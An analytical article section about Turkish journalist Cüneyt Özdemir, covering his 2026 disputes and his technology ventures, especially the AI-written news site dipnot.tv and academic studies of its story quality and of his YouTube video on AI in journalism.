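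Altaylı asked Özdemir to watch the recording again and apologise if he thought the words unworthy of him. 12punto's *Fatih Altaylı'dan Cüneyt Özdemir'e 'özür dile' çağrısı! 'Kendine yakıştırdıysan...'* (2026) quotes his column at length. Altaylı wrote that he had known Özdemir since his early days on Birand's team and had never seen him so angry. Altaylı competes with Özdemir for viewers, but he wrote as a friend, and he also criticised Esen as condescending and closed to other people's ideas. He suggested a better reply than insulting Esen's credentials. Özdemir could have said that advising someone not to tweet does not suit an academic who defends freedom of expression.

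Özdemir admitted a mistake during a July broadcast, when a viewer asked in the live comments whether he had had a certain guest on the programme three years earlier. He said that he had, apologised to his viewers and added that his team should have been more alert, as Sağlam reported in *Cüneyt Özdemir'den Haluk Levent itirafı* (2026).

Later that month he called the musician Hayko Cepkin arrogant for being rude to reporters. Cepkin mockingly accused him of making people targets, according to Haberler's *Gazeteci Cüneyt Özdemir ile Hayko Cepkin birbirine girdi* (2026). The accusation seems exaggerated, since Özdemir was responding to something Cepkin had said in public. But a presenter with millions of followers can expose a person to heavy abuse, as Özdemir should know from his own experience with trolls. Despite these quarrels, he remained at the top of Medya Günlüğü's list of the most-watched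 journalists in October.

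## Technology and artificial intelligence in his work

Özdemir has often been quick to try new ways of publishing. He made a magazine for tablets, sold news items in the metaverse and, in December 2023, launched a news site written by an AI program. Much less is known about his views on AI. His only documented statement on the subject is a short post announcing that site, and the only study of his AI coverage describes a single video in two sentences.

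### Tablets, cryptocurrency and the metaverse

Dipnot Tablet was a digital magazine from Özdemir's company, Dipnot. It probably followed the Dipnot news portal of 2011. Some accounts date it to 2009, which is probably too early, since Apple did not sell its first iPad until April 2010. Most of Özdemir's other work at the time appeared through the Doğan group, so the magazine was an early attempt to publish through his own company.

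"Kripto Zamanlar" ("Crypto Times") was a series about cryptocurrencies on Özdemir's YouTube channel. By 2022 it had 14 videos, about 1 percent of those Çolak and Zinderen counted across the series featured on the channel's home page.

Özdemir made news items in the metaverse and sold them. This may have been little more than an experiment, since Çolak and Zinderen mention no prices or buyers. Viewers could already watch his news on YouTube for free, so the buyers were probably paying for a digital collectible.

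Cryptocurrency and the metaverse were fashionable in 2021 and early 2022, so a team that looks for topics with "the buzz" would have covered them whether or not Özdemir expected them to last.

The Marmara University thesis *Türkiye’de yeni iletişim ortamları, aktörler ve bilginin toplumsal kökenleri*, which takes Özdemir as its example, argues that Turkey's emphasis on technology has helped to produce a new kind of news. It describes the people who make this news as members of the new urban middle class who accept subjectivity in reporting and show "technological optimism". The thesis starts from the sociology of knowledge, which holds that what people know about society depends on the society and period they live in.

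The abstract does not define the term, which usually means a belief that new technology will improve people's lives on the whole. It also does not apply the term to Özdemir by name, though he is presumably one of the people it describes, since he is the only case in the title.

The label "technology optimist" fits Özdemir's record only loosely. Someone can try a new technology out of curiosity or to make money without believing it is good for society. His move to YouTube during the Zarrab trial, for instance, had little to do with optimism about technology.

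### A news site written by AI

Özdemir's most ambitious use of AI was dipnot.tv, a website his YouTube channel already linked to in 2022. In late 2023 he relaunched it as a site whose stories came from an AI program. On 11 December he wrote on X that AI was making the entire site. He called this a first in Turkey but said he was not sure about the rest of the world.

In *Geleneksel Haber Yazma Açısından Bir Yapay Zeka Gazeteciliği Örneği Olan Dipnot.tv’nin İncelenmesi*, Geyik (2025) names two foreign sites written entirely by AI before dipnot.tv, Knowherenews.com and TheBipartisanpress.com. Geyik calls dipnot.tv one of the first such sites in Turkey in the main text, but the first and only one in the English summary.

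News Curator, a program from the company Matnon, collected material from news sites and publishers' feeds and copied text directly from web pages. It then wrote its own versions of the stories and published them on dipnot.tv, each with a notice that AI had written it.

The site promised accurate, fast and interesting news in a text dated 12 December, "Dipnot and the Future of Journalism". The text is weak evidence of Özdemir's own opinions because it too appeared through News Curator.

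Geyik counted 591 stories by 31 December 2023 and gives an average of 22 a day. But Geyik's figures for individual categories, such as 14 or 15 political stories and seven or eight sports stories a week, add up to only about five a day. Either the site published many stories outside those categories or one of the counts is wrong.

Geyik judged the quality by checking one story from each of ten categories, all published between 6 December 2023 and 5 January 2024, against the usual rules of Turkish news writing. Two coders worked independently and agreed on 87 percent of their judgments. The table gives the most telling fault in each story.

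| Story | Named a source? | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Economy: price-list inspections in Istanbul | Yes | Treated spoken statements as written ones |
| Politics: a meeting between two politicians | No | Gave no time or place |
| Education: a dispute over "class mothers" in schools | Yes | Jumped between the ministry's letter and the public debate |
| Health: warnings about Botox | Yes | Moved on to neurological diseases without a link |
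| Diplomacy: the American secretary of state's Middle East tour | No | Cited a "Miller" without saying who he was |
| Finance: markets awaiting American employment figures | No | Dealt with different subjects in the headline, summary and opening |
| Environment: a moving iceberg in Antarctica | No | Used verb forms unsuited to news |
| Sport: Galatasaray and Fenerbahçe's Super Cup records | Yes | Did not mention their coming match |
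| Culture: a cartoonist's exhibition | Yes | Left out a person's surname |
| Crime: the arrest of a gang leader wanted by Germany | No | Omitted details that the interior minister had posted |

The program made few spelling mistakes, and Geyik considers its Turkish fairly advanced. A more serious problem is that half of the ten stories named no sources. None of the ten appeared to have been edited.

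The political story reported that Muharrem İnce and Ekrem İmamoğlu, two prominent opposition politicians, had met for a second time, and speculated about what might come of it. Geyik checked other outlets and found that the information came from one journalist and that there had been no official statement. Readers of dipnot.tv could not tell this from the story.

The story also broke the five Ws and one H rule. Geyik is inconsistent about which stories broke it, listing politics, diplomacy and sport in the detailed results but politics and crime in the conclusion.

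In Geyik's references, the web address of the diplomacy story contains the same title, word for word, as the address of a report by Anadolu, the state news agency. The address of the crime story is almost the same as that of another Anadolu report. News Curator therefore probably rewrote Anadolu's reports without naming the agency, at least in these two cases.

A program that rewrites what is already online will repeat the gaps in Turkish news coverage. This is awkward for Özdemir, whose audience came to him for news that television left out. Such a program would have missed Albayrak's resignation, for example, unless someone had set it to check Instagram.

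Özdemir's statement that AI was making the entire site was true only of the writing, because reporters elsewhere had found most of the facts. Geyik reaches a similar conclusion from the slow flow of news, noting that the program could not use sources outside the internet or report breaking news from the scene. Geyik recommends that journalists work with AI and that editors check its stories before publication.

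Ten stories from the site's first month are a small sample, and language models have improved greatly since then. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes with Turkish verbs and be better at detecting when a story lacks a time or place. But even with a better model, a site needs someone to take responsibility for what it publishes.

The site carried no advertising when Geyik examined it. Semiz Türkoğlu and Türkoğlu (2025), in *The Digital Transformation of Journalism*, also use it as their example of an AI-based news platform.

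### "AI Revolution in Journalism"

Özdemir also discussed AI in a YouTube video. Atasever (2025) translates its title as "AI Revolution in Journalism" in *A Representation of AI Technology in Turkish News Media and YouTube Journalism*. Atasever does not date the video, but the study covers the years up to the end of 2024, so the video is probably no later than that.

Atasever studied how Turkish news media and YouTube journalists portray AI, and how journalists expect it to affect their profession. The YouTube part of the study covers ten videos and the ten most-liked comments on each. Atasever chose videos by Özdemir, Mengü and Altaylı because of their influence and large audiences. The three had about 3.5 million subscribers between them in January 2025, according to Ertuna and Aşik. Atasever added videos from popular science and technology channels for comparison.

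The size of the news sample is unclear. Atasever began with 7.3 million online articles about AI and narrowed them down using keywords such as "risk", "threat", "benefit" and "revolution". The method section gives the sample as 140 articles, ten for every year from 2014, but the conclusion refers to 211. The larger figure may include older articles, since Atasever also looked at coverage from 2005 onwards for background. However, ten articles a year from 2014 to 2024 would make only 110, not 140. These discrepancies matter little for Özdemir, whose video belongs to the separate YouTube sample.

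Atasever sorts the YouTube videos by whether they show AI as something that acts or as something people use:

- **Subject representation** shows AI as an independent force that makes decisions. Atasever's example is Altaylı's "The Luxury of the Future Will Be Analog", which associates AI with control and human dependency and often uses verbs such as "making" and "controlling". Commenters predicted mass unemployment and machines more intelligent than people.
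- **Object representation** shows AI as a tool. In "I Have Seen AI", the channel FluTV explained how AI learns and what it can do, without speculating about disaster. Commenters mostly discussed how useful it was.
- **Hybrid representation** combines the two, usually by discussing the technology together with its effects on society. Özdemir's video is the example.

Atasever puts Özdemir's video in the hybrid group because it both acknowledges AI's potential and critically examines the ethical problems. In the comments, viewers worried about AI's role in journalism but also recognised that it could help produce news.

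That is a reasonable description of a balanced video, but it does not quite show that the video is hybrid in Atasever's sense. Whether AI is useful or harmful is a separate question from whether it is a tool or an independent force. Someone can regard AI purely as a tool and still think that newspapers will use it badly. Atasever cites the verbs that make AI sound like an actor in Altaylı's video, but gives no such evidence for Özdemir's and no count of the comments for and against AI.

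If the description is accurate, Özdemir was more restrained than many other commentators. Atasever found that opinion pieces about AI in the news sample mostly made predictions in an alarmist tone. One might have expected Özdemir to do the same, since he mixes news with comment and often chooses popular subjects.

The contrast with Altaylı is based on one video from each man, which is not enough to establish either man's general outlook. Altaylı's video was about the future of society and Özdemir's was about journalism, where the benefits of AI are easier to see and the dangers are usually smaller. Özdemir might sound much more worried in a video about unemployment or war, and Altaylı might sound calmer in one about newsrooms.

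### Özdemir's own opinions on AI

Atasever describes the video as a whole, so if Özdemir had guests, some of the criticism may have been theirs. A presenter who tries to take a middle position might also raise ethical objections for balance without finding them convincing.

The post of 11 December 2023, at least, is certainly his own. It shows that he was proud of dipnot.tv and thought being first was worth announcing. However, he was promoting a new product, and he did not say whether he expected AI to improve journalism or to replace reporters.

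The dipnot.tv site itself is better evidence of what he was willing to do, because he put his company's name on stories that a program had written and apparently no editor had checked. He must have considered the risk of errors acceptable, at least for an experiment. But the site was separate from the YouTube programmes on which his reputation depends, so it does not show that he would have trusted AI with those.

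As of late 2026, Özdemir has no known statements on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), catastrophic risk, AI regulation or deepfakes (realistic fake videos and recordings made with AI). He may well have discussed all of these subjects, since he comments on the news almost every day and researchers have examined very few of his broadcasts.
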